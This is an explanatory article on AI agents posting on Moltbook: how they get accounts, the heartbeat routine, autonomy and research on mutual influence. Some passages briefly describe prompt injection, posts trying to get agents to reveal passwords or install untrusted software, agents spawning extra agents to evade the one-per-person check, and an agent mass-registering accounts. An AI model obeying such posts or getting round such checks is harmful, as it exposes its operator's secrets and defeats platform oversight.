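# AI agents with their own accounts on social platforms: autonomy, coordination, recruitment and promotion

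## How AI agents get accounts and post

Since early 2026, AI agents have had their own accounts on social networks and forums, where they post, vote and reply, sometimes without a person approving each message. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can open a web page, pick something to respond to, send the response and check that it arrived, all while unattended. The person or organisation that sets up the agent and pays to run it is called the operator.

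An agent's language model reads and writes text, and ordinary software gives the model its tools, meaning commands for fetching a page, running a program or sending a message. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's memory is largely a set of text files that the software feeds back to the model when a new session begins. A text file that the agent reads at the start of a session to set its persona, rules, routine or memory is called a configuration file. An operator can make the agent ruder, for example, by editing this file.

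Automated accounts long predate AI agents. The social bots of the 2010s mostly ran on scripts in which a programmer decided in advance which accounts the bot would follow, which keywords would trigger it and what it would post, often from a stock of templates. Anyone who read the code knew more or less what the bot would do. With an agent, the operator writes a description and the model composes each post in reply to text that nobody foresaw. This creates a weakness that scripted bots did not have. Because the same model reads both its operator's instructions and strangers' posts, a stranger can plant text that the agent treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

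In practice, scripted accounts and AI agents still mix. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest account it found still running in March on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had taken 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. That looks like a script sending actions in batches.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, brought agents of this sort to a wide public. It was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Steinberger renamed it Moltbot after trademark trouble with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, according to Scott Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook* on Astral Codex Ten. He then renamed it OpenClaw. People used the assistant to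 manage their calendars and answer their messages on WhatsApp and Discord, according to DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026). By 30 January 2026, more than 114,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Steinberger went to OpenAI the following month.

OpenClaw runs continuously on the operator's own computer or on a rented server. Zerhoudi and colleagues divide it into skills, a heartbeat, and a gateway that manages the connections and runs the tools. A skill file contains plain-text instructions for using a service and is often fetched from the web. A skill may also include scripts. Thousands of skills were in circulation by the end of January.

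The heartbeat wakes the agent on a schedule to check for something to do, without a new human request. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for operators who connect through an Anthropic login. Early versions read their checklist from a file named HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, newer versions no longer read that file and treat the check as one scheduled job among others, but a new installation still sets up a "proactive check" every half hour.

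The agent's folder also contains configuration files such as SOUL.md, which holds the persona, AGENTS.md, which holds the working rules, and MEMORY.md, which holds what the agent has saved for later. The default SOUL.md that Wilson and colleagues reprint opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It includes instructions to have opinions and to be careful with emails, tweets and anything else public.

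OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a more recent text, is more precise about when an agent needs permission. The agent may freely send posts that the user asked for, but it must ask before taking public actions that the user did not request. This rule may restrict little on a social network, because an operator who has told an agent to join one has arguably requested whatever it posts there.

### Joining Moltbook

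Moltbook is built like Reddit, with topical communities called submolts. Agents vote posts and comments up or down and collect karma. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht began work on the site on 28 January 2026. He bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive and explained to it what he wanted, and the two soon had a working prototype. Unlike other networks, which have spent decades trying to keep bots out, Moltbook tries to limit people to reading. Anyone may read the site, but posts are submitted through an API, an interface that programs use to send commands to a site.

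Joining Moltbook starts with a person. In January, the home page gave operators a single line to send to their agent, telling it to read Moltbook's skill file and follow the instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) went through that file in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after Schlicht started the site. The skill file began with commands for copying four files from Moltbook's server into the agent's folder, followed by commands for registering an account, reading, posting, commenting and creating a submolt.

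An agent registers by sending the server one request, which requires no password or prior permission. The server returns an access key and a link. The agent includes the key in every later request, and the server identifies the agent only by that key, so anyone who has it can post under the agent's name. Within days, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a misconfigured Moltbook database that exposed 1.5 million keys, along with 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

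The operator uses the link to claim the account. This requires a confirmed email address and a public post on X with a verification code, as the Brazilian magazine Exame explains in *Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook allows one agent per person and enforces this by requiring ownership of an X account. The check may be possible to bypass, as Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents that created further agents able to pass it.

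The next step is a reverse CAPTCHA, which Moltbook introduced on 25 February 2026. An ordinary CAPTCHA keeps programs out by setting a task that people find easy. Moltbook's version is a short arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols scattered through the text. A language model can solve it easily, but a person who wanted to chat would soon give up. A new post stays hidden until the agent solves the problem. The agent has five minutes to send the answer, to two decimal places, and ten failures suspend the account. A correct answer only shows that a program was involved, because, as Exame points out, a person can configure a program to solve the puzzles and publish through it. Some agents also fail the check. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 66.8% of posts stuck as "pending" in the week after it was introduced.

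To keep the account active after that, the skill file includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat. If a set interval has passed since the last visit, the agent fetches a second file from Moltbook's server, follows it and records the time. The interval was four hours at first, but Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

Because the agent fetches this routine again on each visit, whoever controls the server can change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. Willison saw this danger immediately and hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users or lose control of the site. Moltbook has used this power for ordinary forum management. Around 1 March it rewrote the routine to put replies to comments on the agent's own posts first, and added a line telling agents not to post just because some time had passed. Since 8 February, Moltbook has also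 limited agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours.

### One heartbeat, step by step

Wilson and colleagues, at Columbia University, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in the spring of 2026 and published the files that directed them, which let readers follow a single visit closely. Their control agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its model and OpenClaw's default persona. The researchers wrote their own heartbeat file and ran it every 20 minutes, instead of the 30 Moltbook recommends.

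At the set minute, a scheduler on the server automatically sends the agent a one-line instruction to check its Moltbook heartbeat and engage according to its SOUL.md. The software loads the configuration files, and the agent opens the heartbeat file, which lists seven steps. The agent requests its home page from Moltbook and answers any comments on its own posts. It also requests the 25 newest posts on the site and picks three that, in the file's wording, "interest you".

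The agent writes and submits a comment for each of the three. The server's response may contain a puzzle. If so, the agent strips out the brackets and slashes, finds the two numbers and the operation between them, sends back an answer such as "15.00" and waits for confirmation. Then it upvotes what it found interesting and follows any agent it has upvoted several times. The sixth step, writing its own post, is marked "if inspired". Finally, the agent saves the time of the visit to a small file and stops until the scheduler runs it again.

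The conversation stays in the model's context from one visit to the next. When it grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, so by the end of the week the agent is relying partly on that summary for what it wrote at the beginning.

An agent that followed its file exactly, making three comments a visit and 72 visits a day, would post 216 comments a day. Moltbook had set a limit of 100 comments a day on 31 January, and if that limit still applied, the agent would have reached it about halfway through the day. The researchers report that when an agent reached a rate limit, its sessions kept running but produced nothing visible, and sometimes a person had to step in and restart things. Each agent ran roughly 400 sessions. The control agent wrote an average of 92 words at a time and posted in eight submolts, mostly the one for general discussion.

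### Growth, sale and size

By its own count, Moltbook had 32,912 agents on 30 January. The count was 1.5 million five days after Schlicht began work on the site and passed 2.8 million within three weeks of the launch, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's data begin on 27 January, a day before Platformer says work started, so the usual launch date of 28 January may be off by a day. Meta bought the site in March. On 1 October 2026, according to a snapshot by Exame, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents and listed 214,000 of them (7.3%) as verified and linked to a person.

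The larger number is nearly useless as a measure of how many agents take part. Registration takes one request and no human, so a short script can create thousands of accounts. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, citing the BBC, reports that one researcher traced about 500,000 of the first 1.5 million accounts to a single address. An agent can also sign up twice by accident. Astral Codex Ten summarises one of the site's most popular early posts, in which an agent complained about its memory limits and said it had forgotten its first registration and made another.

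Counts of active accounts are far lower. Chen and colleagues found 32,644 accounts that posted in the first eleven days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 over the 40 days to 9 March, about 4% of the 2.8 million agents that the site had already claimed in February. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents in a larger collection of more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Accounts that only read leave no trace in such data, but the gap is so wide that they probably don't explain most of it.

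Many of the accounts that did take part soon stopped. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when data collection ended. Some of these agents may have become active again later. But an agent on a half-hourly heartbeat is due to check in 96 times in two days, so if it shows no activity in that time, the simplest explanation is that somebody switched it off.

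The verified figure better shows how many accounts someone has claimed, but not whether the agents behind them still run. It has barely changed since April, when Wilson and colleagues found more than 200,000 verified agents. Activity has become concentrated in very few accounts. In Exame's sample of posts from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts during the first rush.

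### Other routes to an account

On Moltbook, operators supply their own agents. The model writes its text on the operator's side and the site receives only the finished message, which is partly why it is hard to settle who really writes the posts. Other companies host the agents themselves. Meta launched personal agents called Muse in early September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have since made one, according to Meta figures reported by Gizmodo and cited in Finance.ua's *Meta хоче об’єднати мільярди ШІ-агентів Muse в одну мережу*. Mark Zuckerberg wants to link these agents so they can work together, but Meta has not explained how they would cooperate or what data they would exchange. A smaller platform, iLands, opened in July 2026 and requires its agents to earn the credits that pay for their computation.

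Agents also post on sites built for people. Chen and colleagues note that they already contribute to Reddit and to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An agent that can operate a browser can sign up if it has an email address and passes any test the site sets, or it can use an account its operator already holds. OpenClaw's template has the agent take part in group chats "as yourself by default" and post on the user's behalf when the user asks. Other members may not be able to tell an agent's own posts from those it makes for its user, since a site built for people has no claim link connecting an agent to its operator. The site's rules may not allow agents to have accounts at all.

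## How much of an agent's posting is its own

An operator can write every word that an agent posts, or leave the agent running for a week without looking at it. Posts fall roughly into four grades of autonomy. The grades describe individual posts rather than agents, since the same agent may post its operator's exact words in the morning and write its own posts during a scheduled heartbeat at night.

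1. Dictated: a person writes the text, or decides exactly what it should contain, and the agent submits it.
2. Steered: a person fixes the persona and the topic, and the agent finds the words.
3. Scheduled: a person sets only a goal and a timetable, such as taking part in Moltbook every half hour, and the agent picks the topic too.
4. Unforeseen: the agent does something that its operator neither asked for nor expected.

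The control agent that Wilson and colleagues ran at Columbia mostly wrote scheduled comments. Its file told it when to visit and how many comments to write, but the agent chose which posts to answer. Unforeseen posts are harder to identify because the label depends on what the operator expected. Two identical agents could publish the same post, and it could be unforeseen for one operator but not the other. An unforeseen act doesn't have to be clever. If the story is true, the forgetful agent that registered on Moltbook twice did something nobody had asked it to do.

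Readers usually can't tell the grade from the text. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* quotes an early post that made fun of people who boast about getting up at five: "I brag about not sleeping at all." A person could have typed that joke and told an agent to post it. An operator could have asked for a sarcastic persona that jokes about humans. An agent with only a heartbeat and an instruction to join in could have come up with it, as could an agent whose operator had told it to read the site and never expected it to post. In each case, Moltbook would have received the same title, text, community name and access key.

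A post's style doesn't help readers tell whether an agent or a person wrote it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told the Associated Press that language models have learned from Reddit posts and know the science fiction about AI very well. An agent told only to post something on Moltbook will therefore write a Reddit comment full of AI tropes, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. A person pretending to be a bot would probably write much the same. Readers also can't rely on what a post claims about its own background. Reason (2026) quotes someone who wrote of one anecdote on the site that "this conversation never happened" and guessed that 90% of such anecdotes weren't real.

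To judge properly how much of a post is the agent's own, a researcher would need the agent's configuration files and the log of the session in which it wrote the post. To establish that the operator did not foresee the post, the researcher would also need an honest account from the operator. Most people who have studied Moltbook had only the public posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told the Associated Press that the site probably held a mixture of text written by people, text written by AI, and text written by AI on a topic that a person had set.

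### Schlicht's claim that people rarely step in

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, accepts that people may guide or instigate some posts but believes that this is rare, according to Audacy's *They're talking about us*. That would mean agents act alone in nearly all their posting, which is true only if the accounts really belong to agents and an agent that nobody is prompting counts as acting alone. Schlicht would also need some way of knowing how often people step in.

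Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that, at launch, Moltbook had no way to tell an AI from a person with a script, and that anyone could post to it with one simple command. On 31 January, Gal Nagli, the head of threat exposure at Wiz, wrote on X that his OpenClaw agent had just registered 500,000 accounts because Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could create them, according to NDTV. Huamani also cites Nagli but gives a figure of 1 million. The 500,000 accounts that a researcher reportedly traced to a single address may be the ones Nagli's agent registered.

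Wiz also found about 17,000 human owners in the database for 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. That average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical operator ran, because Nagli's test accounts alone would make up a third of the total, or two thirds if he registered a million. Fake registrations make the head count useless, but they don't refute Schlicht, because an account that never posts doesn't affect the share of posts that people wrote.

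The exposed database damages his claim more, because the leaked keys let outsiders act as any agent on the site, including the most popular ones. Anyone could also edit existing posts without logging in, and Nagli changed the title and text of a live post to prove it. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed off the keys by 23:29, blocked editing at 00:44 and secured the last tables at 01:00. Until then, nobody could be sure that a post came from the account it appeared under, and many of the posts that made Moltbook famous date from those first days. Wiz doesn't report that anyone else used the flaw to write or alter posts, so it is unclear how many people did, if any.

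Schlicht couldn't know either, because Moltbook has no access to the exchanges between operators and their agents. His estimate that human guidance was rare looks like an impression rather than a measurement. When he made it, he was still working on a way for agents to prove that they weren't human. The reverse CAPTCHA that followed doesn't show whether a human dictated a post, since an agent that passes it can still submit one that was.

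His claim that many agents post without a person prompting them each time is better supported. The heartbeat exists for this purpose. Mollick, who is sceptical of the more dramatic posts, told NPR that a lot of agents on Moltbook really were connecting with one another autonomously. The remaining question is whether an agent posting this way is acting alone.

### The operator's files

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) argues that an agent is closer to a "directed persona" than to an independent actor, because people write the configuration files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. The operator therefore decides in advance how the agent talks and which topics it takes up, which 10a Labs calls delegated agency. On this view, Schlicht could be right that operators almost never interrupt their agents and still be wrong about autonomy, because what an operator sets up before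 the agent starts can shape everything it posts afterwards.

This is a good objection to Schlicht, but 10a Labs offers it as background to a study of harmful content and doesn't measure how far the files determine the posts. The objection also overstates the operator's role. The agent fills its own memory file, and an operator who keeps OpenClaw's default persona hasn't written the persona. The agent can also rewrite its own standing instructions and so change its behaviour over time, as Modern Descartes' *Agents with agency* explains. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in their training data and shifted their content towards whatever got upvotes.

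If the operator didn't choose the content of a post, it may have come from the model's training. That is how Mollick explains the posts about hiding information from people or plotting to destroy the world. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, told NPR that the danger is agents making independent decisions that people don't anticipate. These views are compatible, because a threatening post can surprise the operator and still be roughly what someone familiar with the training data would expect. The operator's surprise therefore doesn't show that the agent had a plan.

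### What posting rhythm can reveal

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a management researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to detect human involvement without access to the files, using the times at which accounts posted. The idea is that an agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An account whose gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour scores 0.25.

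Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, a score above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed. The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Only the 9,838 accounts (17.6%) with at least five posts could be scored, and it is unknown how the rest would have scored. Of the scored accounts, 15.3% came out as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The claim that people were behind most of the active agents on Moltbook comes from this result. As a share of all accounts in the data, the human-influenced group is just under 10% and the autonomous group just under 3%.

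The cut-offs can also misclassify agents that choose when to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and has the same probability *p* of posting on each visit, regardless of what it did before, its score will tend towards √(1 − *p*). The score will tend to a value below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three in four visits. An agent that posts on one visit in ten scores about 0.95, near the top of the mixed group, even though no person is involved. OpenClaw agents may well skip visits, since a heartbeat file like the one Wilson and colleagues wrote makes posting optional.

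A break in service distorts the score more. Moltbook went offline during the period Li studied, for 44 hours by his count. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown might have nine gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its average gap would be eight hours and the standard deviation 12, so it would score 1.5 and count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but doesn't describe any correction for the shutdown. Moltbook's switch to half-hourly visits, two days after the site came back, would also have made an agent that followed its instructions look irregular.

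Li's figures for shorter periods suggest that this matters. After the restart, 47.9% of the accounts he could score looked autonomous from 3 to 6 February, and 39.3% did from 7 to 10 February, compared with only 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Li thinks that irregularity is easier to see in a longer record, which may be part of the reason. The lowest share, 9.2%, came from 30 January to 2 February, before the restart, so a gap in the record can't explain it. People may well have prompted their agents more in those days, when public attention was high.

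Li checked the method mainly against the restart, when operators had to reconnect their agents because Moltbook had reset every access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that the human-operated agents came back first. But that conclusion contradicts his explanation for the high autonomous share after the restart, which is that heartbeat agents needed no reconnecting and resumed before their operators did. If every agent did need a person to reconnect it, the order of return mostly reflects which operators were paying attention.

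Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li divided his data at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which are about 68 hours apart. His introduction says the shutdown began on 1 February, which would fit the 44-hour figure. Li acknowledges that he worked under extreme time pressure and used AI tools heavily, and that errors may remain.

Nothing else in the data clearly supports the rhythm measure. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human involvement, and at the X accounts of the agents' owners. Neither was significantly associated with posting rhythm. He takes this to mean that each signal detects a different kind of human influence. That is possible, but he had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test the rhythm measure.

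The paper's best-known conclusion is that none of the six viral Moltbook topics Li examined had a clearly autonomous account as its first identified source. The topics included talk of machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. For each, Li looked for the first account to use certain keywords. However, only three of the six were clearly irregular. The score also describes an account's whole record, so it doesn't establish who wrote a particular post. An operator who often interferes may still have let the agent write that one alone.

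The first account to post a manifesto had a mixed score. Li classed the manifestos as human-seeded because they fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after the restart, which he took as a sign that people had been sustaining the topic. But the phrase "my human" also fell steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to a suggestion in Moltbook's own skill file. So a topic can decline sharply even if it didn't depend on operators. The lack of a clearly autonomous origin is a good reason to distrust the early headlines, but it is far from enough to show that people staged the whole thing.

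### Automation without choice

Conversely, Li's method would class a script that submitted a prepared text every four hours as an autonomous agent, because its regular rhythm would score close to zero. The method could misclassify some of Moltbook's busiest accounts in the same way. Exame found three that posted very regularly, about every three minutes, although the site's public limit is one post every 30 minutes. One account, vina, averaged 410 posts a day. Another, neo_konsi_s2bw, wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts in the sample for June to September. Exame couldn't establish whether these accounts have an exemption or whether Moltbook has stopped enforcing the limit.

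Ten accounts like these wrote an estimated 52% of recent posts on Moltbook, up from 6% in the viral phase. The estimate is imprecise because Exame took its posts from four fixed times of day and couldn't retrieve everything on the site, but the rise is large. Unless people share accounts, the ten have at most ten operators, whose decisions about persona, topic and schedule could shape half of what appears on a forum with millions of registered agents. The most common topics on Moltbook therefore partly reflect the tastes of those few people, rather than just what agents like to discuss.

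Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to contain leaked instructions or drafts. Some began with phrases such as "the user wants a short, genuine comment". These leaks suggest that the model was following instructions, which could have come from a person typing or from a file that the software loads on every visit.

Heavy automation means that nobody has to trigger each post, but it doesn't establish who chose the content. A better test is what would have changed the post. If an operator could move the next 400 posts to another topic by editing one line of the agent's instruction file, the operator still chose the topic, even though the posts are fully automated. To show that an agent chose independently, a researcher would have to show that it departed from its file, or that it picked between options in a way that the file, the model's usual tendencies and the posts it had just read don't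 explain. Public posts and timestamps don't provide enough evidence for that.

### Whether the origin matters

Whether a person or an agent is behind a post may matter little to the recipient. *When Agents Talk* cites Li's estimate that people influence most active accounts, but says its own findings don't depend on it. The study found posts that tried to get agents to give up passwords or install untrusted software. An agent that obeys such a post does the same damage whether a person typed it or another agent wrote it unprompted. According to 10a Labs, the risk is that agents "are designed to be trusting". Who wrote the message also makes no difference to the harm when a person loses time or money over an unwanted message from an agent.

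Astral Codex Ten argues that a post that seems to express feelings can be informative whether or not the agent feels anything. Suppose an agent complains on Moltbook about a frustrating crypto project, and whatever produced the complaint also makes it less likely to take on such projects in future. Readers then learn something useful about the agent from the post. Astral Codex Ten applies the same test to the religions on Moltbook. If one forbade its members to use tools on the Sabbath but they kept using them every day, the religion would be talk with no effect on what they do.

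The origin of a harmful post matters to anyone trying to prevent the next one, even if it doesn't matter for judging the harm already done. If a person dictated the post, stopping that person may be enough. If it came from a default persona running on a popular model, other agents with the same setup may soon write something similar, and suspending one account will achieve very little.

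## Whether agents influence one another

One agent influences another only if its post causes the other to behave differently later. Similar posts alone can't establish this. If a hundred agents on Moltbook start posting about memory loss on the same day, they may have picked up the subject from each other's posts. But they may also run on the same model, follow the same line in Moltbook's skill file, or have operators who saw the same news story that morning.

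Every post trivially influences the replies it gets, because the post is part of the model's input when it generates a reply. It is harder to show that a post affects what the replying agent later writes in other threads.

Researchers who study people have long had a similar problem. People befriend those who already resemble them, so friends behave alike even if neither has influenced the other. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally can't distinguish this sorting from influence.

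### An invented example

Fern, a hypothetical agent, posts mostly about home automation. On Tuesday it reads and comments on a post about backing up memory files. A researcher converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar two embeddings are. A score near 0 means the posts are unrelated, and a score of 1 means they match.

Fern's ten posts before Tuesday have an average similarity of 0.20 to the post about backups, and its ten posts afterwards average 0.32, so Fern moved 0.12 closer to what it read. To estimate how much of that move was due to influence, the researcher takes another post about backups from the same day, which Fern never opened. Fern's earlier posts average 0.21 against that one and its later posts 0.30, a move of 0.09. Fern would probably have made most of the 0.12 move without reading anything. Perhaps everyone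 was discussing backups that week, or Fern's operator had just lost some files and edited its instructions. The researcher attributes the remaining 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03 to influence.

Even the 0.03 difference is doubtful evidence of influence, because Fern chose which post to open and may have picked the one closest to what it was about to write anyway. To rule this out, the researcher would have to choose at random which of the two posts Fern sees, and do the same for many other agents, since a difference this small in one agent could easily be noise.

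### Before and after a comment

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a test of this kind on Moltbook, but without random assignment. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared the 20 posts it had written before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and measured whether its writing had moved closer in meaning to the post. They repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day on which the agent hadn't commented. In both cases the changes centred on zero, and the two distributions largely overlapped. Comparing short sequences of words instead of meanings gave the same result.

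Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether agents learn from votes. They split each agent's posts into batches of ten, picked the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each, and checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the successful ones. The posts moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Agents were also as likely to drift away from the site's average content as towards it. The researchers conclude that agents on Moltbook interact without influencing each other, and that their posts seem to come from their model or initial prompt.

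This is the best evidence against lasting influence on Moltbook. The result was close to zero even though the test was, in one respect, biased toward finding influence. The comparison posts were random rather than on the same topic, so an agent that had just become interested in a topic for some other reason would have looked influenced.

But the test could easily miss a brief effect. If a post changed only the agent's next post, by 0.20, the average over 20 posts would move by 0.01. The agent may also have read some of the comparison posts. For example, an agent running Wilson and colleagues' heartbeat file sees 22 posts per visit that it doesn't comment on. If those posts also influence it, the comparison understates the effect.

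The agents in the test were also unusually active. An agent needs 40 posts to fill both windows, while *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7.0 posts per agent. Li, Li and Zhou found that the busiest agents drift least, so their test may have covered the agents that are hardest to influence.

### Upvotes, personas and norms

Feng and colleagues followed 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February and reported nearly the opposite, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they measured the share of its posts that came after its highest-scoring post. They treat a share above half as a sign that upvotes encouraged the agent to post more. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

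Chance could produce much of this pattern. If an agent's best post falls at a random point among its *n* posts, an average of (*n* − 1)/2*n* of them will come later. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 49% for an agent with fifty. Less popular agents would therefore have lower shares because they posted less. Chance doesn't explain the 60%, but an agent's best post may tend to come early for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, in which case everything it wrote afterwards counts as a response to the reward.

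In Moltbook's early days, an upvote may not have meant that any agent liked the post. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists a post called "NUCLEAR WAR" with 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in its data. It also describes a post with working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents strayed from their stated personas after their most successful post. Of 9,214 agents, 71.0% matched their persona less closely afterwards, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But the study had no comparison group of agents without a successful post, and in the same data similarity also fell during agents' first week, from 0.509 to 0.476. Machine-formatted posts for minting a crypto token make the result even harder to interpret, because an agent that switched from chatting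 to minting would seem to abandon its persona regardless of the votes it had received. These posts made up 57.2% of the collection and 96.0% of everything posted on 9 February.

Their evidence for norms comes from 189 submolts with at least 100 posts each. Software grouped the posts by meaning, and a language model then judged whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each group followed a clear norm. It judged that they did in 47.2% of the 861 groups. But posts nearest the centre of a group are bound to be alike, and a shared model or script could explain the similarity as easily as agents learning from each other. Some of the groups consisted almost entirely of token posts.

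The complaints about those token posts are more persuasive evidence of influence. In communities that had nothing to do with crypto, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood of token posts. Of these, 305 complained about it, or roughly one complaint for every 2,000 token posts. Some agents' posts clearly affected what others wrote, because otherwise there would have been nothing to complain about. But the researchers didn't test whether the complaints made the spammers stop, which they would have to do to enforce a norm.

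They also found that 13.7% of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. They call this contagion, but a divisive topic could provoke hostility in the post and in each comment separately.

### Newcomers that already fit in

Li, Han and colleagues analysed 100 days of data, up to 6 May, which gave slower changes time to appear. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the 42 submolts they studied and significantly less alike in eight. If agents were adapting to their communities, those that stayed longest should have converged most. But among agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, similarity did not rise significantly in any of the 12 converging submolts.

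Newcomers' first posts, however, already resembled those in the submolt they chose, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other submolt. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40. On this account, a community can develop its own way of talking without any agent changing, because agents that already fit in join and the others leave sooner.

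The newcomers' good fit has other possible explanations. An agent that posts in a cybersecurity community will probably write about cybersecurity, so its post will probably fit there better than in a random other submolt. The agent may also have read the community's posts just before writing its first and copied them, which would be influence rather than attraction. The agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well their first posts fitted, and even agents with generic profiles fitted better than chance. Copying could therefore explain much of the fit, although the operators' private instructions, which the researchers couldn't see, may also have sent agents to suitable communities.

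Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a site with hardly any sorting. By their count, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio, and 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. This differs from what Li, Han and colleagues found, partly because they left out the huge general submolt and the thousands of small or quiet ones. The 42 submolts they kept contain only about 12% of the posts in their data.

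### Crowds, votes and replies

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia have the longest record, which runs to 6 October, and they emphasise how human Moltbook looks in aggregate. A few posts and communities attract most of the activity. The rate of new comments on a post is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post gets comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. An earlier study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

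Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in how upvotes relate to comments. Upvotes on Reddit grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a thread with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes and comments diverged because the heartbeat routine drove agents to comment but didn't make upvoting an explicit step. This would explain why upvotes are scarce. But if agents were equally reluctant to vote in every thread, upvotes would fall by the same proportion in small and large threads, and the exponent would still be 1. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also ruled out downvotes, the post author's standing, votes that level off early and contentious content, but they don't know the cause.

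These totals are weak evidence for or against influence. If agents always read the newest posts first, posts will get fewer new comments as they age, even if no agent ever affects another's later behaviour.

Moltbook looks much less social in studies of who replies to whom. These studies measure reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run in both directions. Reciprocity was very low in all four studies below, including *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), which counted only comments made directly on posts. In human online communities, reciprocity is commonly 30–60%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues.

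| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 4.1% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 20,040 | about 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 1,044,201 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 3.3% |

Zhang and colleagues call the agents' social activity an "illusion of sociality". Within days, agents had opened 50 communities about religion and were constantly discussing government and the economy, but 47.3% of all communities became inactive within an hour of opening. The agents that talked most about consciousness and identity interacted with 38% fewer partners than those that talked about them somewhat less. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented under their own posts.

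However, agents could still influence one another despite low reciprocity. A newspaper columnist can influence readers without writing back. Two agents reading the newest posts on a site with thousands of others may also never meet again. The typical account in Price and colleagues' data was active for only 2.48 minutes from its first recorded action to its last, which leaves almost no later behaviour for anyone to influence.

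### Why the studies disagree

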